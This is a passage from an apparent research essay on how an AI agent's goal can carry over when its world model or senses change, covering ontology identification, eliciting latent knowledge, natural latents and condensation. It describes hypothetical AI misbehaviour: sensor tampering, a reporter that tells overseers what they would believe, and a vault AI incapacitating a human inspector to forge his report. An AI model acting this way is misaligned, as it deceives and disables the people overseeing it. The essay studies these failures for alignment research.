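Some engineered systems depend on reward in the same way. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, consider agents whose observations change drastically and permanently, for example from coordinates in a maze to an overhead picture of it. In the old task, an agent learns an encoder, which turns each observation into a short internal code, and two predictors, which forecast the next code and the immediate reward. After the change, the agent keeps both predictors fixed and trains a new encoder so that their forecasts are accurate again, along with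 a new policy. Across seven environments, this made learning markedly more efficient than starting from scratch.

The fixed reward predictor acts like an old utility function, and the new encoder like φ. However, the agent still receives true rewards in the new task and trains on them, so it never has to rely on the translation to know its goal. Sun and colleagues also assume that some function maps new observations to old ones while preserving both rewards and the effects of actions. A higher-resolution camera satisfies this assumption, since the agent could blur the picture. The assumption fails for the brick because forgetting the smell turns its readings into an ordinary "full", but pouring no longer has the effect that the old model predicts.

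*Reward as Observation* (2026) considers the same kind of change, in which the task and the reward stay fixed but the observations are entirely different. It trains policies based on the reward, and these worked without retraining both after a switch from two-dimensional to three-dimensional images and on a Stretch mobile robot in photorealistic simulations of real buildings. This shows how much of a skill can survive new senses when something outside the agent keeps supplying the reward, but a larger robot on its own has no such outside source.

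### Checking the old model as a summary of the new

Another approach treats the old model as a simplified account of the new one and asks whether the simplification is sound. Causal abstraction is the general theory of this. In the account given by *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a high-level model abstracts a low-level one if a map links their variables and interventions at the two levels have consistent results. Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane (2026), in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*, call this interventional consistency: intervening on the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as making a suitable intervention on the summary. If τ is the summarising map, the condition for pouring is

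$$\tau(\text{pour}(s))=\text{pour}(\tau(s)).$$

τ passes the test if it maps both fresh and sour milk to "milk". It fails if it maps a brick to "milk", because the brick is still there after pouring and still counts as "milk", whereas the old model predicts "no milk". Mapping the brick to "no milk" passes. So far the test agrees with bisimulation, and it doesn't require rewards.

The problem returns if the old model includes the scale as a variable. It then has a law that the scale reads "empty" when there is no milk on the shelf, and counting a brick as "no milk" breaks that law. Neither label works for the brick, so the old model isn't a valid abstraction of the new one wherever there might be a brick. I think this answer is more useful than de Blanc's, which always produces a best fit and so gives no obvious warning when the fit is bad. A robot could use it to separate the states where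 its old goal carries over from those where it should ask its designers. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives an error measure from the consistency condition, so the warning can also show how bad the fit is.

Other work requires designers to specify less in advance. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) use abstraction maps to carry learning between decision problems that describe a situation with different variables and levels of detail, with online advertising as an example. Massidda and colleagues start with only some of the high-level variables, such as a treatment and its outcome, and look for the missing ones. In the larder, the designers might have defined only "restocking" and "milk". If hot weather affects both, a model with just those two variables will mix the effect of the weather with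 the effect of restocking, so it needs weather as a third variable.

Their algorithm finds such additions for linear models, given the low-level causal graph. There can be several minimal solutions (in one of their examples, adding either one variable or three works), though at most one satisfies a further condition on the model's coefficients. Designers still have to specify which measurements make up the starting variables. If one of those variables is "milk", the algorithm can build a sound model around it but can't correct a bad definition of milk.

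A translation also has to be reasonably simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. So if a robot's new model is a neural network, such a map could match it to the old larder model even if the network had learned nothing about milk. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that networks encode their concepts linearly. *Natural Latents* (2025) instead restricts the concepts, and gives conditions that guarantee they can be translated.

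### Goals defined by experiments

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proposes avoiding translation by writing a goal that already applies to every model. Its reward functions depend only on how the world would respond to anything the agent might do, not on the names of states. States that no experiment could tell apart must get the same reward. If a state behaves in every experiment like a coin toss between two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. According to the essay, de Blanc's translation probably doesn't follow this second rule, since nothing in its criterion enforces it.

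The essay proves that each such reward function corresponds to some experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the time the experiment began. The agent doesn't have to run the experiment every time, which matters when the experiment is destructive. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look at them, but this triggers machinery that ruins them, so the agent should check occasionally and otherwise leave the shutter closed.

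In the larder example, the designers could define milk as whatever makes the scale go from "full" to "empty" when the robot pours. The essay assumes a fixed list of possible observations, as de Blanc does, but a robot that gains a sensor can still apply this test by ignoring the new sensor's readings. Fresh and sour milk get 1, and the brick and the bare shelf get 0. The definition stops working if the robot loses the scale, and it also counts a jug of water as milk.

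## How could a goal find its object in a model nobody designed?

To move a goal from an old model to a new one, someone first has to know how the old one represents the goal's object. The larder robot's first model had a state called "milk" because its designers put it there. A robot that learns its model from raw experience may have no such state, or one that nobody can recognise. Its designers then have to find what represents milk in a model they didn't write, and they may have to do so again whenever a new sensor leads the robot to relearn the model.

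### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses an imaginary agent to explain the difficulty. The agent has unlimited computing power and tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the agent observes the world through a webcam and, like AIXI, uses computer programs to predict its observations. The agent's designers can interpret only the output of the best program, which is a prediction of the bits the webcam will send. The program may contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding that model or reading its format.

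In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, the program simulates a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. To count the real diamonds, the designers would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and learn how its members think. They would then have to hope that the members had a concept of diamond and had kept count of the diamonds outside the simulation.

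The designers might try to avoid this by asking for pictures of diamonds, since they know what those look like in webcam bits. The agent could then take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds, much as an agent with a delusion box would. If the designers added a second webcam and asked for pictures on both, the agent would only have to show pictures to the second one too.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

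Suppose the designers instead allow only hypotheses they can read. Every world the agent considers is made of indivisible atoms, roughly as physicists pictured them in 1900. The model represents each atom by a number for its element, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. A fixed rule computes the webcam's readings from the simulated light that reaches it.

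The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest explanation left is a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside this computer, though it isn't obvious what actions it would take.

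Letting the agent believe in nuclear physics would not be enough to fix this. Suppose it gives nuclear worlds a probability *p*, which its actions don't affect, but its utility function assigns the same number *c* to all of them because they contain no basic atoms to count. If *D* is the number of carbon atoms in diamond, the expected utility of an action *a* is

$$E[U\mid a]=p\,c+(1-p)\,E[D\mid a,\ \text{atoms are basic}].$$

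The first term is the same for every action, so even if *p* is 0.999999, the agent chooses exactly as it would if it were certain that atoms were basic. Its choices depend only on the improbable worlds where its old definition still applies.

A person would probably conclude that carbon atoms are the ones with six protons in their nuclei, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and treats finding a formula for it as an open problem. The entry also says that an agent with limited computing power would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics. Such an agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms only when doing chemistry. It could break the link to its goal just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

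A new sensor could give the atoms-only agent observations that indivisible atoms don't explain. The sensor would also need its own rule for calculating its readings from the simulated world, since the existing rule covers only the webcam. Designers could write that rule for a microphone, because atoms can carry sound, but they would struggle to write one for a neutron detector, because the agent's worlds contain no neutrons.

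### Ways to point the goal at diamonds

A less drastic restriction would limit hypotheses to a language that can describe many kinds of world but that people can still read. One candidate is the language of dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence one another over time. Designers can use such a network to work out what caused a sensor reading, a question that has no clear meaning for an arbitrary program. Yudkowsky hopes that in a rich enough language the simplest accurate model would already have a category for diamond, perhaps as category number 803,844.

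More senses should make that more likely, because a category that predicts how a stone looks, scratches and conducts heat is more useful to the model than one that predicts only how it looks. But a language flexible enough to describe our world can probably also describe a computer, so the best model might be a readable network that simulates a program we can't read.

Designers could also search the model for something with the right structure. For carbon, they might look for an object with six parts of each of three kinds, and for diamond, such objects bonded to four others in a tetrahedral arrangement. They could repeat the search after every change to the model, whatever number the model assigned to the category. The search works only if the model represents that structure. A webcam gives an agent little reason to learn about chemical bonds, but an X-ray instrument that reveals crystal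 structure gives it a good reason.

The search can still find too much or too little. A loose description such as "things bound to four similar things" also fits silicon, whose crystals have the same structure as diamond. A detailed description may match nothing if the model represents each diamond as a single solid lump.

Another option is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever caused them. But a picture has many causes, including the lens, the lamp, the stone and the photographer. A new sensor helps most directly here, because it provides a second route to the same cause. Suppose the agent also touches each stone with a heat probe. The lens affects only the picture, so it can't be the common cause of the two readings, but the photographer still could be, because the choice of stone affects both. The probe also can't always distinguish diamond from other stones,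 since moissanite, another gem, conducts heat well enough to register as diamond on many such probes.

Christiano has pointed out that this method could also fail if a distant civilisation ran many simulations of the agent, because the most probable cause of the agent's readings might then be that civilisation's computers. Adding sensors wouldn't help, because the simulations could supply their readings too.

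If several things in the model fit the goal's description, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers, which seems better than pursuing a mixture of all the matches. But then the agent has to identify its programmers. If its goal defines them as whoever types at a certain terminal, anyone who takes over the terminal becomes a programmer, and replacing the terminal leaves the agent with no programmers. If its goal defines them as particular people, the agent has to find those people in its new model, which is the original problem again. A microphone would let it recognise them by voice as well, but an impostor could imitate their voices. The programmers could inspect the model themselves to prevent misidentification, though they might have to do so after every major change.

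A commenter on the entry objects that realistic agents wouldn't have this difficulty, because an agent that first learned what a programmer is from its perceptions could use the same method under a new theory of physics. The commenter thinks diamonds tempt people into writing fixed definitions because they are so easy to define, and that such definitions would obviously fail for anything more complicated. This is a good objection to the atoms-only agent. But an agent that learns a concept from its perceptions has to work out what they are perceptions of, so it faces the same difficulties as one that looks for the cause of pictures.

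### The guarded vault

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, restated the problem for neural networks in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In its example, a vault contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. An AI controls the devices. Its predictor takes the start of a video and a planned series of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly. But a plan that lets a thief put a screen in front of the camera can also produce a video that people would rate highly.

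To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably had to represent the screen somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's model. For example, if that model records what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point in the vault contains the diamond. A human simulator uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe.

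| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that shows a picture of it | diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can reliably label the first two cases but not the third, so both reporters get perfect scores in training. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

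Christiano and colleagues think de Blanc's method of translating goals has a similar weakness. If tampering makes one state look like another, the translation that best reproduces the old model treats the two as the same. The larder brick is a small example, because it reads "full" and was therefore counted as milk under de Blanc's criterion.

### Why more cameras narrow the gap without closing it

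A new sensor shows people more of what is happening, so a reporter that simulates them is right more often, though how much more depends on the question. In the larder, someone who sees only the scale and guesses that a full shelf holds fresh milk is wrong 30% of the time. The smell sensor eliminates these errors. If the question is whether the shelf holds milk of any kind, the same person is wrong only when there is a brick, which is 10% of the time. The smell sensor doesn't reduce this error rate, because sour milk and a brick give the same readings.

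These figures also assume that nobody is choosing the cases. The vault's AI searches for plans that look good, so it may well find whichever deceptive cases the extra sensors still miss. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. Even a person who visits the vault and writes a report is a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself.

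The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes a contest for solutions to the vault problem, includes a thought experiment in which a thief raises the screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The camera catches the first nine attempts, but the tenth takes about 2 milliseconds and falls between two frames. The human simulator's answer then suddenly changes from "No" to "Yes", while the direct translator's stays the same. A camera eight times as fast would catch attempts ten to twelve, and the simulator's answer would change at the thirteenth instead.

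One contest proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would then barely change the internal state but would reverse the sentence's meaning, so a truthful reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

One reply to the vault report suggests that a new sensor may be more useful as a test if the people who label the training cases can't see it. If the reporter has learned to simulate people who watch only the camera, it will sometimes report that the diamond is there when the hidden sensor shows that it is gone. The test wouldn't expose a reporter that had learned to simulate people who can see both the camera and the hidden sensor.

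Other proposals try to make translation easier for a network to learn than simulation. A human simulator might be more complicated than a translator because it has to contain a model of how people reason. But a translator has to handle everything in the predictor's model, so with a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be the simpler of the two. Another proposal is to penalise reporters that rely on later stages of the predictor's computation, since a simulator needs the finished video. This fails if a thief tampers with the camera first and decides afterwards whether to steal the diamond, because the predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes what is true.

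People could also improve their own understanding, perhaps by adopting whichever model of the world predicts the videos best. They could then label more cases, as long as that model still included diamonds and thieves. If it didn't, they would again have to find diamonds in an unfamiliar model.

The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center awarded $274,000 to the best of them. It also gave a counterexample to each main family of proposals. These counterexamples show how a method could fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and distrusting a plan if any reports tampering.

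### What the designers' own words refer to

The vault problem is about simple questions whose answers people would agree on if they knew the facts. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts with a person's own model of the world, which may be so mistaken that even the person's questions rest on an error. Wentworth asks which features of the world, or of another agent's model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model.

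This is hard because people care about how things really are, but they define what they care about using concepts from their own models. An AI that adopts a person's model also adopts that person's mistakes, while a better model may lack the concepts the person's values depend on.

Asking people to judge the results doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world lower if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice mass killings that nobody has reported. The AI could conclude that the person wants killings kept out of the news. More cameras would provide more pictures, but nobody could look at enough of them to judge a whole world.

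Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts like "tree". Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and you can learn about others by examining one. An alien with very different concepts could notice the pattern for the same reason, but there is no such pattern for ghosts.

### Can answers about plain facts be enough?

Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that no automatic method can safely extend people's concepts to every unfamiliar case using only a limited set of factual answers. Suppose a method that learns from easy cases never answers "Yes" when the truth is "No", and correctly answers "Yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones. The designers can then add its new answers to the easy cases and repeat the process. If they can always train a predictor that has learned something useful about the remaining cases, the process continues until it covers them all.

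Flint doesn't prove that the process would get that far, and offers the argument as a step towards an impossibility result. The difficulty is that people extend their concepts partly according to what they value, and a list of plain facts doesn't seem to contain that information. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All the dog's organs work, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules might have taught the robot what a healthy dog is without mentioning them. A new sensor could detect the change in the molecules, and a compass could detect that the dog had turned round, but neither reading would show which change mattered to the owner.

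Several readers replied that the method doesn't need to answer every question. It could label the mirror-image dog "ambiguous", and a planner could choose only plans with clearly good results. One reader added that Flint already assumes success in the ambiguous cases when setting the conditions, so the strange conclusions aren't surprising. Flint answered that knowing when to call a case ambiguous also requires knowing what people value.

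The replies seem right about the vault, where a stolen diamond is clearly a loss and a planner can avoid strange cases. Flint's worry applies better to an agent that has to act in situations its designers never imagined, where it may not be able to choose a plan whose results everyone would call good.

### Several problems under one name

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that researchers use "ontology identification problem" to refer to several different problems and shouldn't expect one solution to fit them all. Some involve a change in the model's level of detail, and others a change in the setting where the agent uses its concepts.

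| Kind of change | Example | What might preserve the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | heat turns out to be molecular motion | a law linking the old concept to the new |
| Multiple realisation | different brain states can all be pain | evidence from behaviour, or a wider theory |
| Incommensurable theories | Einstein's physics replaces Newton's | an understanding of both theories |
| Environmental context | a program that reads letters starts to read punctuation | checking which model serves the goal better |
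| Social context | "person" comes to include people once held as slaves | evidence from how people speak and behave |

The punctuation example is close to adding a sensory channel. A program that receives only letters can't distinguish "You know what this is" from "You know what, this is…". Pärnpuu suggests letting such a program compare its success with and without punctuation and keep whichever model does better. This works if the goal is to write as people do, because the measure of success stays the same. It would not settle the larder robot's goal, because adding a smell sensor makes it unclear whether sour milk counts as success.

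Pärnpuu accepts that real cases often combine several of these problems and that a unified solution may eventually appear. The vault report gives some support for treating them separately for now. Christiano and colleagues expect translation between physical theories to be comparatively easy, and worry more about networks that reason in ways no human concept describes. A law linking carbon to six protons might preserve the diamond maximiser's goal, but it wouldn't help anyone find what represents a diamond in such a network.

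In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that the vault problem has a solution that works in every case. Researchers have continued to write about these problems since then. In a May 2025 post listed on LessWrong's topic page *eliciting latent knowledge*, David Matolcsi discusses estimating low probabilities as an obstacle in the Alignment Research Center's research programme. Two posts from 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* in June and *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* in August, link to *The Pointers Problem*.

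## When is a concept guaranteed to carry over to a model with more senses?

Designers would have less searching to do if they could state a goal in concepts that any good later model must contain. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell prove that such concepts exist, and the proof holds even if the later model has senses that the earlier one lacked. A concept must meet strict conditions to qualify, and "there is milk" doesn't meet them in the larder example.

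### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

A latent variable Λ mediates between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> if the two are independent once Λ is known:

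$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The latent variable Λ is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so that Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable with both properties a natural latent.

The main intuitive example is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a sealed container. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be the detailed states of two regions of the gas, some distance apart. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region, so it is (nearly) redundant. The temperature also mediates between the regions because the molecules move chaotically, so once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the details of one region from those of the other.

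Suppose that Alice's latent Λ is natural and that Bob's latent *M* is anything that mediates. Given any value of *M*, the two observables are independent, so *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are independent too. But both always equal Λ, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it never varies. Λ therefore has a single value for each value of *M*, which makes it a function of *M*. Any model that explains why the two regions of gas are related must contain enough information to determine the temperature, even if it has no variable for temperature.

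No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent, because once *X*<sub>1</sub> is known it can't vary with *X*<sub>2</sub>, and he can use *X*<sub>2</sub> for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it has to be a function of each of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> separately, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell require from the start that both agents' latents mediate, because a latent that doesn't mediate leaves part of the relation between the observables unexplained.

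The proof assumes only that Alice's latent is redundant and that Bob's mediates. This helps with goals, because a goal often concerns only part of what two observables have in common.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Few concepts meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If *M* mediates to within ε<sub>med</sub> bits, and either observable determines Λ to within ε<sub>red</sub> bits, then the uncertainty about Λ that remains once *M* is known is at most

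$$H(\Lambda\mid M)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. All the flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the batches exactly and ε<sub>med</sub> is 0.

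The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median. The exceptions arise when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the median is then close to a fair coin toss, which has 1 bit of entropy, so the error should be roughly 0.06 bits (the exact calculation gives 0.058). The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the median. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

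The median isn't a natural latent, because the count of heads in one batch helps to predict the count in another even when we know that both have more heads than tails. Each could still contain anywhere from 501 to 1,000 heads. But a model that contains the bias also approximately contains the median, so a goal about the median could carry over to that model.

### One robot before and after an upgrade

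Alice and Bob can be the same robot before and after it gets a new sensor. The later model may include extra observables, and it may differ from the earlier one in any other way. It only has to predict *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> as before and have latent variables that explain how they are related. Any natural latent Λ in the old model is then some function *g* of the new latents *M*, and a goal defined on Λ carries over as

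$$U'(m)=U(g(m)).$$

The function *g* gives each new state exactly one old value, whereas de Blanc's map could divide a new state between several old ones. The robot still ranks the old outcomes the same way, and its goal is still about the thing that both of its old readings revealed.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the translated goal will sometimes be wrong. By a standard result in information theory, someone with *h* bits of uncertainty about Λ can guess it with an error rate of at most *h*/2. In the coin example, the uncertainty is at most 0.12 bits, so a goal scored from 0 to 1 would be off by at most 0.06 on average. This average is over the situations the old model predicted, but an agent that pursues a goal changes which situations arise.

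"There is milk" fails the test for the larder robot, which starts with only a scale. The two observables can be readings from different times, so suppose the robot reads the scale twice, five minutes apart, and nothing happens in between. "Something is on the shelf" is an exact natural latent for these readings, because either reading reveals it and, once it is known, neither reading gives further information about the other. "There is milk" meets neither condition. A "full" reading leaves a one-in-eight chance of a brick, so neither reading determines whether there is milk. And if there is no milk, the readings are still related, because both will be "full" if there is a brick and "empty" if the shelf is bare.

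So the theorem guarantees that the robot's later model will contain the concept of a loaded shelf, by which a brick would count as success. It doesn't guarantee that the model will contain the concept of milk. The four-state model used earlier happens to contain it, but a later model with only a variable for load would explain the old readings equally well.

Making bricks rarer doesn't solve this. If only one full shelf in a thousand held a brick, the scale would determine "there is milk" to within about 0.01 bits and the approximate theorem would apply, but "something is on the shelf" would be almost the same variable as "there is milk". A goal about load would look like a goal about milk until the robot discovered that bricks are cheaper and started putting them on the shelf.

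Better sensors at the start would help more. Suppose the robot had begun with a fat meter and a sugar meter, each of which responds only to milk, fresh or sour. "There is milk" would then be redundant, so any later model that explained why the meters agree would have to determine whether there was milk. Designers who expect to upgrade a robot therefore have a reason to give it two separate ways of detecting whatever its goal is about.

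### Where the guarantee stops

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. The larder's scale and smell sensor don't meet this condition, so they have none. The scale can read "full" with or without the smell of fresh milk, and the smell can be absent whether the scale reads "full" or "empty". Any quantity that each sensor determines by itself must therefore be constant, and conditioning on a constant doesn't make the two sensors independent.

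The two agents also have to divide their observations in the same way. This is easy when a robot keeps its old sensors and gains another. If the new sensor replaces the old ones, the theorem applies only if the later model still predicts what the old sensors would have read. The error bound also grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest combining them into larger groups, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

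A harder limit is that the agents must agree on their predictions, and approximate agreement is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an essay from 2024, gives a counterexample in which two agents make approximately the same predictions but their natural latents contain very different information. Suppose that two readings each consist of a million random binary digits. The old model is almost certain that the second reading copies the first, and the new model is almost certain that they are unrelated, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>. The models' predictions differ by about 50 bits, which is tiny next to a million. Yet the old model's natural latent contains all million digits, and the new model's contains essentially nothing. This matters in practice because retraining a robot after an upgrade usually changes its old predictions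 at least slightly.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the function *g* exists. Bob's latent could be *X*<sub>1</sub> itself, in which case someone would still have to calculate Λ from the raw readings. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. In the guarded vault example, the theorem would guarantee that the predictor's internal state determines where the diamond is, but it wouldn't provide a way to train a truthful reporter.

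### Learning what several sensors share

Research on identifiability comes closer to a method for finding the shared concept. It studies when a learning method is certain to recover the variables that generated its data. A single set of independent samples is usually not enough to guarantee this without further assumptions. If a sensor mixes the variables nonlinearly, recovery is generally impossible, even when the variables are independent of one another.

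A second sensor that observes the same situation can make recovery possible. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, consider sensors that each respond to only some of the variables. A patient's X-ray may show a broken bone, a scan the damage to the tissue around it, and a blood test an infection. Yao and colleagues train one network *g<sub>k</sub>* for each sensor's reading *x<sub>k</sub>* to minimise

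$$\sum_{k<k'}E\,\|g_k(x_k)-g_{k'}(x_{k'})\|-\sum_k H(g_k(x_k)).$$

The first sum is small when the networks' outputs agree, so training leads each network to discard whatever only its own sensor detects. The second sum rewards varied outputs, which stops the networks from agreeing by always producing the same number. Yao and colleagues prove that, at the minimum, each network's output contains all the information about the shared variables and nothing else.

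Adding a sensor can reduce the number of variables that all the sensors share. In an example from Yao and colleagues, four sensors each respond to five of six variables. The first two sensors share four variables, but all four share only two. If a robot's goal concerned one of the two variables that dropped out, retraining the robot to make all its channels agree would remove that variable from the shared representation. Yao and colleagues avoid this with a second theorem, in which a single network for each sensor recovers what that sensor shares with each possible combination of the others. The variables that the old sensors shared then remain available after the upgrade.

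The theorems recover the shared variables only up to a smooth, invertible function. If two sensors both respond to temperature and humidity, the networks might represent them as two different mixtures, which someone would still have to separate. The theorems also assume that each reading determines all the variables its sensor responds to, and that those variables are continuous. Comparing several scales could therefore recover the weight on the shelf, but not whether the shelf holds milk.

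*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* compares classes of observations instead of sensors. It proves that hidden concepts are identifiable if the classes differ enough, without assuming what type of concepts they are. If the classes differ enough for only some concepts, it still gives guarantees for as many concepts as possible.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share. Most world models contain many concepts, each relevant to only some of the observables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is about how to divide information among such concepts.

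In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little total text as possible. If two subjects both use differential equations, putting the equations in a separate notebook tagged for both reduces the text fetched, because a visitor who asks about both subjects needs the equations only once.

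*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and three words are then chosen independently from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Storing the words separately takes 2 bits each, so looking up two words means reading 4 bits. But the two words contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic. If the topic has its own notebook, tagged for all three words, answering any question means reading exactly as many bits as the answer contains. If the topic is tagged for only two of the words, some questions again require reading more bits than their answers contain.

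The topic is also an exact natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. Suppose a new camera shows a picture of an animal or a tool, whichever matches the topic. The best arrangement adds a tag for the picture to the topic's notebook, but the notebook still contains the same single bit, so a goal about the topic would carry over unchanged.

Eisenstat proves that if two sets of concepts both organise the same variables almost as well as possible, they must approximately correspond. For an upgraded robot, those variables would have to be its old readings or questions it could already ask. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) expects a one-to-one match when the concepts are clearly separated in scale. Otherwise, a few concepts in one model may together determine a single concept in the other. For example, a robot might have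 one variable for the rough shape of a tree and others for its branches. If the branches are nearly as large as the tree, another good model might divide the same information differently. The robot could still keep a goal about the tree by computing the old tree variable from several of the new ones.

As with natural latents, a good arrangement may not exist. Demski notes that some sets of variables can't be condensed well even approximately, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is required. Eisenstat wants less artificial examples than the current ones, which involve biased dice.

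Kirchner has begun applying the theory to trained networks, using its score to compare methods for extracting concepts from small language models. The score usually ranked the methods sensibly. On artificial data with known concepts, one common method, the sparse autoencoder, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. But Kirchner did not test the theorem itself, which would mean checking whether two sets of concepts that both score well correspond to each other.

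### Do networks trained on different senses converge?

Networks might share concepts in practice even where no theorem guarantees it. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from images, text or something else. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that different networks tend to form the same concepts.

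Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten other images that a vision network represented most similarly and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. They counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The lists overlapped more for more capable language models.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more images. With the original 1,024, one vision network and one language model agreed on an average of about 1.35 neighbours out of ten, against about 0.1 expected by chance. With 15 million, they agreed on only about 0.08. The networks may share broad categories but little fine detail, which would explain the drop. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision network can find a car in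 the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still agreed on 3.5 to 6.2 neighbours out of ten in the larger collections.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, the strongest new models showed less agreement with the vision network than the old trend predicted. The trend partly continued when the researchers ranked the models by how well the models predict text. More detailed captions increased the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

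Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. A wider network has more dimensions in which chance similarities can appear, and a deeper one has more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data could produce. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

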